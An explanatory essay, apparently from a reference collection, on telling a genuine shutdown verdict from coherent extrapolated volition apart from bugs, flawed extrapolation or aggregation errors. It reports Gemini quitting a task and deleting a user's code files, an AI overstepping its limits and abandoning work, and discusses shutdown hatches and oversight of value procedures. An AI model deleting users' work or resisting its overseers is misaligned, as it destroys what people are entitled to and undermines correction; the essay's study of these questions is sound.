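# Telling a genuine verdict to shut down an AI from a malfunction of its value procedure

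## What is a shutdown verdict from a value procedure?

A value procedure is a process by which an artificial intelligence (AI) works out what goals it should have. Programmers who write the goals themselves might be wrong about what is good, or even about what people want, and a powerful enough system would impose the mistake on everyone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes an alternative called indirect normativity, in which programmers specify only an abstract condition that good goals must meet and the AI finds goals that meet it. In the best-known version, the goals must be what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

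That inquiry could show that people who had thought the matter through would not want such a machine running at all, and then it ought to stop. But a broken procedure could issue the same instruction. A stop output is any instruction from the value procedure to shut down the running system, whatever caused it. A genuine verdict is a stop output that the procedure produces because the people whose wishes it extrapolates do reject the running system. A fault is a bug, a bad extrapolation, a mistake in combining many people's wishes, or an act of manipulation that makes the output differ from what those people want.

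Nobody has built a value procedure of this kind, so any answer has to start from proposed designs. Most later discussion goes back to the design in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses the diamond is in A and asks a helper to hand him that box. The helper knows it is in B.

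Fred picked box A only because he guessed that it held the diamond. Yudkowsky thinks that giving him A would therefore not help him, even though it is what he decided on. Had Fred known where the diamond was, he would have picked B. He will predictably wish he had chosen otherwise if he gets A, but not if he gets B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense, as opposed to what he decides, his volition. Saying that Fred "really" wants B is therefore a prediction about a hypothetical Fred who knows one more fact than the real one, though the difference is so small that people rarely notice they are making a prediction.

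Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a well-behaved AI should look like. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different educations would lead him to different designs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he would have become. Still, some of his wishes apply without that education or those answers. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system in paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

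Yudkowsky calls the computation that produces the answer a dynamic. It takes a model of Fred's mind, together with facts that the AI knows and Fred does not, and returns an account of Fred's volition. He adds that the name guarantees nothing, since one could call a process a volition-extrapolating dynamic even if it only replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of the leaves. This matters more for shutdown than for most other outputs, because a one-word answer such as "stop" gives a reader very little evidence of whether the process modeled Fred or a plant.

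### From Fred to everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would agree on wanting if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. The diamond case is an example of knowing more. Thinking faster covers conclusions a person would reach with another week of thought or a better brain. Growing up farther together means that the AI should model how people change one another's minds, rather than model each person in isolation.

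Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to follow people's wishes about what sort of people to be. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts others, but in fact Fred simply hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to hate nobody one day. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Fred's extrapolated objection overrules his present decision. A shutdown verdict would do the same for a whole species, because people want and build the system today, but the people they would become do not want it to run.

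LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces a remark by Yudkowsky that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that are coherent. The term does not assert that those wishes agree. Coherence also depends on more than how many people share a preference, so a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%.

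The procedure's output can describe a population rather than each individual in it. Yudkowsky imagines an approximate extrapolation that yields, for instance, 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. The figures are only illustrative. On this model, the proposition in a genuine shutdown verdict would be that this system should not run, and the procedure would hold an estimate of how many extrapolated people accept it and how strongly, with a margin of error.

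Yudkowsky intends CEV only as an initial dynamic, the first version of the value procedure, which may replace itself with whatever the extrapolated people prefer. He describes its task, finding out what solution people want, in increasingly general terms. The narrowest question is which dynamic for extrapolating volition people would choose, and a broader one is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. The most general version is an instruction to write "a piece of code that humanity wants to run", which he grants might not be any kind of friendly AI. Bostrom describes a process that runs once and then hands over to a successor, which might be a paternalistic AI, a democratic world government, or a set of background rules under which everyone gets an endowment to use as they please. A choice this open also includes having no successor at all.

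### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. He calls these measures ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if given one but would complain indignantly if refused one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, together with how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred's wish for box B is at short distance because he would accept at once that he wants it. Yudkowsky puts Steve's case at medium distance, where the conclusion looks obvious only after long education and argument. At long distance, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible.

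Only spread and muddle add to what he calls chaos in the system. A wish can be perfectly predictable and free of contradiction, yet so distant that nobody alive could follow the reasons for it. A stop output might well be like this.

Yudkowsky would allow people little more than short-distance extrapolation of one another's wishes. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view should stand, because people are unreliable at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thinks a machine needs different precautions, one of which is that distance and spread should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than they weaken a warning not to. Suppose that humanity's very distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one can now understand. This would not justify filling people's lives with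 cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Whether a shutdown verdict counts as a small or a large prohibition under this rule depends on what would happen without the system. The rule favours warnings, and a shutdown seems to be a clear example of one. But the rule also requires less consensus to prevent an outcome when that outcome occupies a narrower range of possible futures, and a shutdown rules out every future in which the system runs.

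### Four routes to the same halt

A shutdown is a verdict only when it happens because the extrapolated people reject the system. In the 2004 design, the system can also stop because the extrapolation is too chaotic, because the procedure cannot predict human moral judgments, or because somebody outside says no.

In a rejection, the extrapolation works correctly and predicts that people would not want their extrapolated volitions carried out. In Yudkowsky's account, the system then either replaces itself with something else that people want or undergoes an orderly shutdown. A rejection therefore leads to shutdown only if people want nothing put in the system's place. A genuine verdict must also come from the extrapolated people, so a vote held today against the machine does not count as one, though it may be a good reason to switch the machine off.

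A halt from chaos occurs when spread and muddle grow too high. In Yudkowsky's account, a young AI must not guess at this point. It must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown, and the failure must be visible and safe. Nobody has rejected anything in this case. Such a halt is easy to confuse with a verdict to shut down, because Yudkowsky accepts "humanity does not want anything" as a possible result of the inquiry, and the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that people's wishes form no coherent whole, so there is no answer, or it can mean that people want nothing to run, which is an answer.

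Later writing treats widespread incoherence as a sign of bad design. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, disagreement about pizza toppings is no reason to stop, since the AI can leave pizza toppings alone. But if the procedure finds incoherence everywhere, the builders have probably chosen a silly way to define volition and ought to rethink it. For example, if it found no coherent sense in which people would rather not be killed by a paperclip-making machine, the fault would probably lie in the procedure. On this view, a shutdown caused by widespread incoherence is first a reason to doubt the engineers' definition, and only then evidence about humanity.

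The procedure can fail even earlier, at prediction. Suppose that human moral judgment depends on something in living brains that no computer can reproduce, which Yudkowsky plainly does not believe. The procedure would then detect that it cannot predict people's moral judgments, and he expects the attempt to fail early, visibly and harmlessly. A chaotic extrapolation, by contrast, may rest on a good model of people whose wishes are unsettled, whereas a failure of prediction means that there is no good model.

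Strictly speaking, a "no" from outside the value procedure is not a stop output. The programmers may decide to halt the work, or they may appoint a last judge, a person who inspects the outcome before launch and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to steer a running CEV but lets them switch it off at any time before the final launch. They may do so even if the procedure worked flawlessly and recommended going ahead. In a design described on Arbital, an extrapolated version of the project's contributors votes on the result for humanity, and the AI shuts down safely if both the main result and a fallback lose that vote. This case is less clear because extrapolated people reject the outcome. It still counts as an outside refusal because those people are the project's contributors, not humanity at large, and their vote is a check placed around the procedure.

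An observer who finds the machine stopped may be looking at any of these. Yudkowsky's demand that failures be visible would help a good deal if it could be met, because a message that the extrapolation is too chaotic would show the observer what kind of halt it was. But the procedure can report only the faults it detects. If it misses one, it may label a confused extrapolation as a settled wish.

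### The escape hatch

Yudkowsky calls the system's ability to stop on a rejection an escape hatch. He criticized the designers of rival schemes for picking a few moral principles for an AI without asking what would happen if they had picked wrongly, and for including no escape hatch. He argues that CEV needs no extra rule telling the AI to shut down if people turn out to object, because the escape hatch follows from the question that the procedure already answers.

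The AI models people and extrapolates what they would want, including what they would think of an AI that models them and acts on the result. If they would object to such an AI, carrying out their wishes means shutting down, even if no line of code mentions shutdown. The procedure also looks ahead, so if people would predictably be horrified later, that changes what the AI does now.

In his own brief example of a genuine rejection, the procedure learns to predict humans successfully, and then predicts that they would not want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them. Here the procedure works well enough to predict that humans would object to it, whereas in the carbon atoms case it does not work. Relying on the unwelcome prediction in order to stop is not paradoxical, because the prediction has already been made and stopping is the only remaining way to respect the objection.

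The example fits poorly with the rest of the theory, because extrapolated people know more than real ones. If the objection rests on a false belief about souls, it ought to disappear, just as Fred's preference for box A disappears when he learns where the diamond is. The objection would count only if it survived the correction of that belief, as one wish does in Yudkowsky's story of Fred and Steve. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, and his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. People might similarly keep objecting to mechanical prediction after giving up the theology behind the objection.

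One argument for leaving the hatch implicit is that every rule added to an initial dynamic makes it more complex and may be wrong, which is why Yudkowsky is wary of adding them. An explicit shutdown rule would also need its own definition of an objection, which is what the procedure is meant to find out. However, a separate rule would have its own trigger, which engineers could examine and test separately. The implicit hatch depends on the same modelling, extrapolating and combining of wishes that produce every other answer, so an error in any of these steps can cause a mistaken shutdown or prevent a warranted one.

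### Bostrom's shutdown clauses

Ten years later Bostrom made the rejection case explicit. He thinks humanity's extrapolated volition could conceivably wish CEV to do nothing at all, in which case the AI should safely shut itself down once it has established this "with sufficient probability". His main addition is this probability threshold, which makes stopping a decision under uncertainty, although he doesn't give a number. He distinguishes shutdown from ordinary restraint, in which the AI refrains from acting on issues where it cannot predict what people would wish but can still act on others.

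The same chapter describes an AI with a different goal, to do what is morally right, which it must use its superior intelligence to work out. This goal also has a shutdown clause. According to the summary of chapter 13 on the blog Productivity Readers (2020), an AI that finds no adequate non-relative truths about moral rightness should go back to CEV or shut itself down. In a blog post on Bostrom's argument, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) similarly notes that one may instruct a morality-seeking AI to shut down if it discovers that there is no objective morality. He is inclined to think that there is none or that the notion makes no sense, and on that view the AI would be expected to shut down.

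So the morality-based goal does allow for shutdown, but of a different kind. Its designers instruct the AI in advance to stop if it makes a particular discovery about ethics. That discovery would not show whether anybody wanted the AI to run. Stopping for this reason would resemble the failure of prediction more than the rejection, because the question would have no answer the AI could use. If the AI went back to CEV instead, a genuine verdict would become possible again.

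### Where the idea stands

Yudkowsky's paper was, by his own account, out of date within two days of his writing it. He left the superseded passages in and marked them. The rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, including the one that gives warnings more weight than instructions, might create so much inertia that people could never replace the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved them out of the core of the initial dynamic and allowed them back only if they would not prevent that replacement. He kept the escape hatch, but the change leaves open how much agreement a shutdown verdict needs, because the rule that would have required less agreement for a "no" may not be included. He added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

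Yudkowsky kept CEV but gave it a much smaller role. Arbital's page on CEV presents it as an ideal target for builders who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with something complicated, and advises against it for a first attempt. An AI on an open-ended mission of its own is harder to make safe than one with a limited task. CEV is also recursive, and even phrases like "know more" depend on so much human judgment that the AI might have to learn to do what its makers mean before anyone could tell it to carry out CEV. The first advanced system should therefore perform some limited, fairly simple task, and CEV might be a target that everyone in a project could accept for their second. In a 2023 note on the same page, Yudkowsky conceded Thomas Cederborg's objection that one way of bargaining between extrapolated people would give a small, malicious minority enormous power.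 He then wrote that CEV probably was not a good thing for unenhanced humans to try to implement, even with a long time to deliberate.

LessWrong's page on CEV, last edited in April 2026, still explains the proposal in its 2004 wording, but notes that people now often use "CEV" for whatever an idealised version of a person would want, without reference to AI. The recent posts it lists show both uses. A December 2025 post by Roger Dearnaley offers an alternative to CEV grounded in evolutionary psychology, and an April 2026 post is titled "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad".

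## What makes such a verdict genuine?

A genuine verdict has to come from the extrapolated people, but nobody can ask them, because they exist only as predictions of the value procedure. An engineer who claims that the procedure has misrepresented them therefore needs a standard for representing them correctly. There are at least three possible standards, and the same shutdown output can meet some and fail others.

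### Three standards

Under the narrowest standard, a verdict is genuine if the program did what its specification requires. The specification is the engineers' exact description of the computation, including which people to model, what knowledge to give them, how many years of growth to simulate and how to combine the results. If that computation yields "stop" and the machine stops, the output is correct in the way a calculator's sum is correct. A "stop" would be incorrect if a memory error had changed it from "continue".

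A more demanding standard requires the specification to capture what its designers meant by "what people would want". If they turned that question into a computation badly, even a flawless run will compute something else.

The last standard is that the people concerned would accept the result on reflection. This can differ from what the designers meant, because the designers may misunderstand what it is to want something, or share the blind spots of their time. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations might regard sending children to school, or keeping chimpanzees in cages, as we now regard slavery. Designers who took such a practice for granted could include it in their idea of healthy moral growth. They would then get the extrapolation they intended, but the people whose values they extrapolated might still reject it on reflection.

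Whether people would accept a verdict on reflection is easy to test only when the extrapolated wish is at short distance. For wishes at long distance, Yudkowsky says he can imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing so. On that view, people could accept a shutdown without understanding the objection to the system, if they understood why they should trust whoever was objecting.

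### A shutdown that goes as designed but not as planned

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the initial dynamic "works as designed, but not as planned". He is describing a system that harms people after launch, but the distinction applies equally to one that shuts down.

Suppose a team keeps its specification simple by extrapolating each person separately. The program gives every simulated person more knowledge and fifty more years to think, but leaves out conversation, friendship and argument. Yudkowsky compares this mistake to a person making decisions alone in a padded cell. Suppose also that, after fifty years alone, the simulated people have lost all interest in one another and object to anything that acts on behalf of humanity as a whole. The program finds strong agreement, with little spread or muddle, that the system should not run, so it shuts the system down.

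In this case, the program matches its specification perfectly. But the designers wanted to know what people would want if they had grown up farther together, and the program computed what people would want after decades of solitary confinement. The verdict is genuine if "the extrapolated people" means whatever minds the specification produces, but it is a false stop if the phrase means people as the designers intended to extrapolate them.

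Most people would probably side with the designers in this case. Yudkowsky's example of infants is harder to judge. A six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, since that plan comes from the infant's genes and parents. A procedure that extrapolated only what is in the infant's mind might turn it into something very intelligent and quite unlike a person. To Yudkowsky this looks like following philosophy off a cliff, though he grants that the civilization of the thirty-second century might defend it and ask what entitled him to judge. If such infants helped to produce a majority against the system, the designers might call that an error, but the later civilization might think the designers were wrong.

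### Evidence or definition

Part of the disagreement is about what extrapolation is for. Suppose Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. That could be good evidence that B is better for him, or it could be what makes B better for him.

Philosophers who take the second position often defend ideal advisor theories. On these theories, something is good for a person if, and because, a fully informed and rational version of her would advise her to pursue it. The theories refer to what this version would advise, rather than what she would want for herself, because the two versions need different things. Someone going to the cinema has reason to look up when the film starts, but her fully informed self already knows and so has no wish to. The word "because" distinguishes these theories from the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. People who hold that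 view could agree that a perfect advisor would always recommend those things, but they would say that the advisor recognises their value rather than creating it.

CEV looks a lot like an ideal advisor theory, but one can defend it more modestly as a technique for an AI to learn what people value with reasonable accuracy. The difference affects which objections matter, because a definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a technique only has to be reliable enough for its purpose. One proposal is to simulate several versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and have them vote and trade as a kind of parliament. None of these versions will have lived every life they have to compare, so it would be strange if their bargain defined what was good for the person. But she would surely know more about her values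 after seeing how they voted.

What counts as a fault in a shutdown verdict depends on whether extrapolation is evidence about the right answer or defines it. If it is evidence, the verdict can be mistaken even when the program matches its specification. People can check it against other evidence, such as what real people say once they learn the relevant facts, or what a different method predicts. If extrapolation defines the right answer, nothing outside the defined process can show that the verdict is wrong, and the only possible errors are departures from that process.

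That still leaves room for plenty of errors, because no program could carry out the ideal process exactly. Yudkowsky describes the ideal as adding knowledge to someone's mind, letting the person think for a year, and watching how their opinions change over fifty years of growing up. The program has to estimate the outcome. A bad estimate departs from the definition, so people who hold either view can call it a fault.

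Treating extrapolation as a definition also raises the question of why we should idealize people at all. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) illustrates the problem with a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check that their watch has a good battery, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the battery would not matter. Similarly, the natural reason to consult better-informed people is that they are more likely to get something right, but on the definitional view there is nothing independent for them to get right.

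One reply compares value with colour. Perhaps to be red is just to look red to ordinary viewers in ordinary light. A white wall under a red lamp would then look red without being red. A definition can therefore depend on people's responses and still exclude some of them as distorted. This seems to me a good but limited reply, because people agree much more about what counts as ordinary light than about what counts as ideal moral development.

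Yudkowsky has supported both views. In one passage he says that he can only take the reply his extrapolated self would give and "call it the right answer". But he also says that a CEV has "no moral authority", and that he would be under no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. He says such a disagreement might mean that he had missed some reasons, that his own extrapolated volition differed from humanity's, or that the extrapolation was wrong.

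These passages are compatible if the first is about a perfect extrapolation of Yudkowsky and the second is about a real machine's estimate for all of humanity. The perfect extrapolation would define the right answer for him, while the machine's output would only be evidence of what people want. But he also gives another possible explanation, that a different initial dynamic might have worked out differently. This is more troubling because it suggests that even a perfect calculation would depend on which extrapolation the programmers chose.

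### Whether idealized selves have authority

One argument against giving idealized selves the final word is that humans have no clear set of values to hold fixed while checking whether idealization has changed them. If a machine had the goal "make paperclips" written in one place in its memory, its engineers could make it cleverer and then check that the goal was still there. Human desires, habits and moral intuitions aren't written in one place, and they conflict with one another until idealization makes them consistent.

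It is hard to tell whether people have learned something or been corrupted. Suppose an essay with no false statements or errors of logic persuades nearly all its readers that no machine should ever act for humanity. The system shuts down if the procedure gives everyone full information, including the essay, but runs if the procedure leaves the essay out. The readers think they have understood something important, while other people think the essay has brainwashed them. More facts would not settle the disagreement, since both groups can agree on what the essay contains and what it does to people.

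Letting people's present views about good reflection decide which procedure to use would make those views immune from criticism, even though they are also confused. Someone might approve of a method of reflection, discover that it would make her abandon something she loves, and reasonably conclude that the method was at fault. Letting her idealized self choose the method is no better, because we would first have to know how to idealize her. There is also no obvious place to stop adding checks, since a hundred copies of her might find mistakes that ten copies missed in a thousand years of looking.

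Yudkowsky recognized that it is circular to ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because "wiser" is not yet defined. He proposed asking instead what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then what definition that wiser self would choose, and so on until the answers stop changing. The process starts from the actual person, but it does not guarantee that two reasonable starting definitions will lead to the same answer.

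One conclusion is that hypothetical selves are advisers, and that actual people must decide how far to trust them. Someone who learned that her idealized self would be a tyrant could refuse its advice. On this view, a genuine verdict to shut down an AI would be an important fact about what people would think under certain conditions, but people today would still have to decide what to do about it.

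I doubt this gives present people the right to ignore any verdict they dislike. Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred, could also say that he does not care what a less hateful Fred would think. If that were enough to reject the verdict, extrapolation could never correct anyone. The argument shows that idealizing people does not automatically give their decisions authority, but it does not show that their unidealized decisions have more.

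### No objectively correct extrapolation

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that even a sufficiently intelligent AI could not work out the correct way to extrapolate people, or notice if its programmers had chosen a different one. There are a vast number of ways to map a human being to some other mind, and in his view none of them is objectively correct, so more intelligence would not help the AI find the correct one.

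Small choices can also have enormous effects. In one of his thought experiments, a small religious group follows two holy laws that conflict. One forbids negotiating with heretics, and the other requires members to do everything possible to raise their children in the faith. The group ends up controlling the AI if its extrapolated members agree to negotiate, but a rival group controls it if they refuse. The outcome depends on how the procedure resolves a conflict that the real members have not. A shutdown could depend on a similar detail, such as whether people who both fear powerful machines and want their help become more fearful or more hopeful as they learn.

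Cederborg concludes that we cannot rely on an AI to notice that it has the wrong extrapolation procedure, for the same reason that we cannot rely on it to notice that it has the wrong goal. The procedure determines the goal, and an AI that judges everything by that goal has no reason to regard the procedure as a mistake.

This is convincing, but it mainly concerns motivation. Cederborg accepts that the AI would understand exactly what was going on. It might predict quite accurately that its designers would be appalled to learn that they had put everyone in padded cells. But it would not treat their reaction as a reason to change anything unless they had separately built it to report or correct such misunderstandings. An AI with that additional aim could detect a departure from what its designers meant, but not from the one true extrapolation, if there is no such thing.

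### Requiring the extrapolated mind to approve

One possible solution is to require the extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that produced it. If a wiser version of you endorses every step that led to it, that seems to be a good sign. Yudkowsky's formula for CEV includes a similar requirement, that the AI extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". His procedure checks whether a person wants a particular desire to count before it works out what that person's volition implies.

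The requirement that an extrapolation procedure be approved by the mind it produces from a person is too easy to meet. Successful brainwashing may include making the victim grateful for it. Cederborg gives the example of an invented mind called Dave, who approves of an extrapolation procedure if and only if it produces Dave. Any procedure that turns a person into Dave therefore meets the requirement.

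Suppose that any reasonable extrapolation of p would lead to a mind that objects to procedures that strongly favour minds like Dave. Adding the approval requirement makes E such a procedure, so the reasonable minds object to it and are excluded, while Dave remains. Dave may then end up representing p because p's more thoughtful selves would have disliked minds like Dave. The procedure could also settle on a mind that does not understand extrapolation well enough to see the problem.

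Nobody in this story is in a position to complain, because Dave is delighted, the real person does not understand what has happened, and the AI takes its goal from the procedure. Asking what a properly idealized version of the person would say raises the original question again.

Cederborg considers a project that extrapolates a person to decide whether to switch off an AI, and uses another extrapolation to define the AI's goal. Suppose both extrapolations rest on the same mistaken assumption about human minds. An extrapolated person who understood the mistake might shut the AI down, but he would also disapprove of the procedure that produced him, because it contains the same mistake. Requiring the extrapolated person to approve of that procedure would therefore exclude him and favour someone who did not see the mistake.

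A genuine verdict could also be lost inside the value procedure itself. In Yudkowsky's example of a genuine rejection, people do not want a machine without a soul to predict them. They object to the procedure, so they would fail the approval test. If the program then searched for other minds that did approve, it could erase the genuine verdict before anyone saw it. The result would be much like overriding the verdict, except that no one would have done so knowingly.

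The approval requirement would not exclude every objector. A person might approve of using machine predictions to find out what people want, but object to a machine acting on those predictions. That person could meet the requirement and still vote to stop. Meeting it also doesn't show that a stop output is genuine, since a version of Dave who wanted every AI shut down would approve of the procedure too. Cederborg argues against relying on the requirement for safety, but says he is not arguing against the requirement itself. He adds that a proper assessment would also have to consider minds that actively oppose the procedures that generated them.

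### What imperfect standards can still do

Some extrapolations are better than others, even though there is no single correct one. Similarly, some men are clearly bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. We can tell that a potted plant is a poor substitute for Fred without a complete theory of human values. The designers of the padded-cell procedure could recognise their mistake by comparing the specification with what they had meant, without knowing what a perfect specification would be.

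Agreement between different procedures can also make the choice among them less important. Careful people might propose several ways to extrapolate what humanity would want, which differ in how much knowledge they add, how long they allow for reflection and how they combine people's wishes. If nearly all of them lead to rejecting the system, we have good reason to take the rejection seriously even if we cannot say which procedure is best. This reasoning could still fail, because the people proposing the procedures might all share a false assumption, but most reasoning about what other people want is fallible too.

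If the procedures disagree, there may be no fact about whether the verdict is genuine. Yudkowsky thought that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. He accepted this as long as they all led to a nice place to live. It is harder to accept when one definition leads to a running system and another to a shutdown. If both began from a reasonable account of what people would want, the shutdown verdict is correct on one account and mistaken on the other. Engineers who dismissed it as a fault would be choosing between the two accounts, even if they believed they were only fixing a bug.

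## Which faults produce the same output?

Suppose the engineers agree on what would make a verdict genuine, and then their machine halts with a stop output. Most of the ways a value procedure could break would not end in an orderly shutdown, so to take the possibility of a fault seriously, the engineers need to know how one could produce this particular output. Several kinds of fault can, some of them in only a few steps.

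### Bugs

A value procedure has to store a number for how strongly the extrapolated people favour the running system, and the programmers have to decide whether a positive number means "for" or "against". If two parts of the program use opposite conventions, overwhelming support comes out as overwhelming rejection.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports a mistake of this kind in a real system. The researchers were training language models to write text that people would rate highly, but a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people rated worst. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model's low-rated text was still fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so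 the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to halt training, as Toyota workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord.

That model did not extrapolate anyone's values, but it does show that a program can optimize for the exact opposite of its goal while the rest of it works well. The reversed output in 2019 was outrageous enough that anyone who read it could see something had gone wrong. A reader might not notice the same fault behind a verdict to shut down, because "stop" can be a reasonable answer.

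Yudkowsky's measures of trust in an extrapolation would not reveal a reversal either. Spread measures how much the predictions vary, and reversing every prediction doesn't change that. If a sound procedure finds that between 78% and 82% of people favour the system, the reversed one finds that between 78% and 82% oppose it. Muddle also stays the same, because reversing all of a person's wishes doesn't change how much they contradict each other.

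A reversal can also enter through the data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes flipped preferences as ubiquitous in the human feedback that developers use to train language models. In the paper's model, a person forms a preference, and outside factors may reverse it before it reaches the data, with a probability that differs from one comparison to the next. This variation is dangerous because the flips can collect around one question, perhaps one worded with a double negative. More answers to that question would then only make the wrong result look more certain. If a small share of answers flipped at random instead, a large sample would still give the right result.

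Another sort of bug turns a failure to compute into an answer. Programs often use zero or an empty list to mean both "the answer is nothing" and "there is no answer". Suppose the procedure runs out of memory while modelling what people want, and passes on an empty list. The next part of the program treats the list as a finding that people want nothing, and shuts the system down. Halting may be the right response to a failed computation, in which case only the explanation is wrong. But people who believed that explanation might abandon the project for good, when a computer with more memory would have given the opposite answer.

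In 2025, users of Google's chatbot Gemini reported that it gave up on tasks and gave reasons for quitting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports to between June and early August. One message, which appears in TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing*, begins with "I quit". In it, Gemini writes that it has made too many mistakes to be trusted, that it is deleting the whole project, and that the user should find a more competent assistant. According to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*, the chatbot then deleted the code files it had created. On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, attributed the behaviour to an "annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix. Windows Central reports that Google had already made some updates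 while it looked for a permanent solution.

Gemini was trying and failing to solve users' problems, and it was not extrapolating anyone's values either. Still, its message reads like a considered resignation, with reasons that would be sensible from a human contractor, and Google attributed it to a loop.

That explanation also seems incomplete. A loop explains why Gemini repeated a phrase dozens of times, but not why it repeated that particular phrase. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that when researchers gave models from several families impossible puzzles and kept rejecting their answers, only Google's Gemini and Gemma families produced strongly negative emotional language. In an earlier test, where some puzzles were solvable and researchers replied "Incorrect" to every attempt, frustration rose with each turn in both Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-4. So something about these models beyond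 a loop probably contributed to what users saw. Similarly, engineers who find a bug behind a shutdown might have found only part of the cause.

### When the extrapolation goes wrong

The program can also be free of bugs and still extrapolate people badly. One of the philosopher David Sobel's 1994 objections to ideal advisor theories is that a person's fully informed self might think the actual person would be better off dead. Someone might say she would rather die than live on with a severe brain injury. Her idealized self, with far greater understanding and abilities, might see her present life in much the same way.

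People's extrapolated selves might regard the lives of the actual people as hopeless. They may then see no point in a system that prolongs and improves those lives, so they could reject it and have it shut down. They might also ask for something much worse.

Yudkowsky replies that the objection may come from a quirk in how people judge outcomes. We tend to see outcomes as gains or losses from our present position, and a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. An idealized self with the same quirk would compare an ordinary life with its own and see an enormous loss.

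But this habit also makes people inconsistent. In laboratory experiments it can lead them to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any procedure that aims at consistent wishes therefore has to replace the habit with a way of valuing the outcomes themselves. Yudkowsky would then give the idealized self an accurate model of the actual person, so that it no longer assumes she would feel what it would feel in her place. It could see that a modest improvement would bring her great joy. He thinks Sobel's objection would probably not arise for such a procedure, and that the two steps are not special pleading because the procedure needs them anyway.

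This is a good reply, but it applies only to procedures that include both steps, and a team that left one out could bring the problem back without noticing. The reply also depends on the diagnosis being right, and an idealized self might look down on ordinary lives for reasons unrelated to loss. A reader of Arbital's page on CEV suggests another repair, which is to give the idealized self only the knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. The idealized self would then regard her as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how she could improve her life. That may well work, but the same page summarises CEV as extrapolating people who know everything the AI knows, so the repair would mean giving up part of the proposal.

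Sobel also argued that an informed judge could not compare possible lives fairly. To know what each life is like, she would have to live it. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect her experience of the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she ends up with separate judgments, made in different states of mind, which may conflict.

Arguments raise the same difficulty. In 2008 a commenter called Marcello, responding to Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics, pointed out that which arguments people come to trust may depend on the order in which they hear them, and even on their mood at the time. Suppose an extrapolated person first hears that the system could end most diseases, and later that nobody could overrule it. She may see the loss of control as a problem to be managed. If she hears about the loss of control first, she may see every later benefit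 as bait to make her accept it. The same two true claims could therefore lead her to want the system run or stopped, depending on which she heard first.

Yudkowsky's measure of spread would deal with part of this. If the procedure presented the arguments in many different orders, the results would be scattered, and it would not report a settled wish. But if engineers save computing time by giving everyone the arguments in one fixed order, people who might have gone either way all reach the same conclusion, and the procedure reports strong agreement with hardly any spread.

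How far the procedure extrapolates may also matter. If people were twice as clever and had ten times as long to think, perhaps they would reach similar conclusions by almost any route. If they had a million times as long, small differences might grow, and different routes could lead to very different conclusions. An objection that appears only after extreme extrapolation would then be weaker evidence of a genuine verdict than one that appears early and persists.

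### When combining people's wishes goes wrong

Once the procedure has extrapolated each person's wishes, it has to combine them into one answer. Yudkowsky's rule that the procedure should "listen carefully for 'no'" means that a warning needs less agreement than an instruction. This is sensible if a mistaken refusal does less harm than a mistaken action, but it also means that the system can be stopped by a smaller number of objections that people don't really have.

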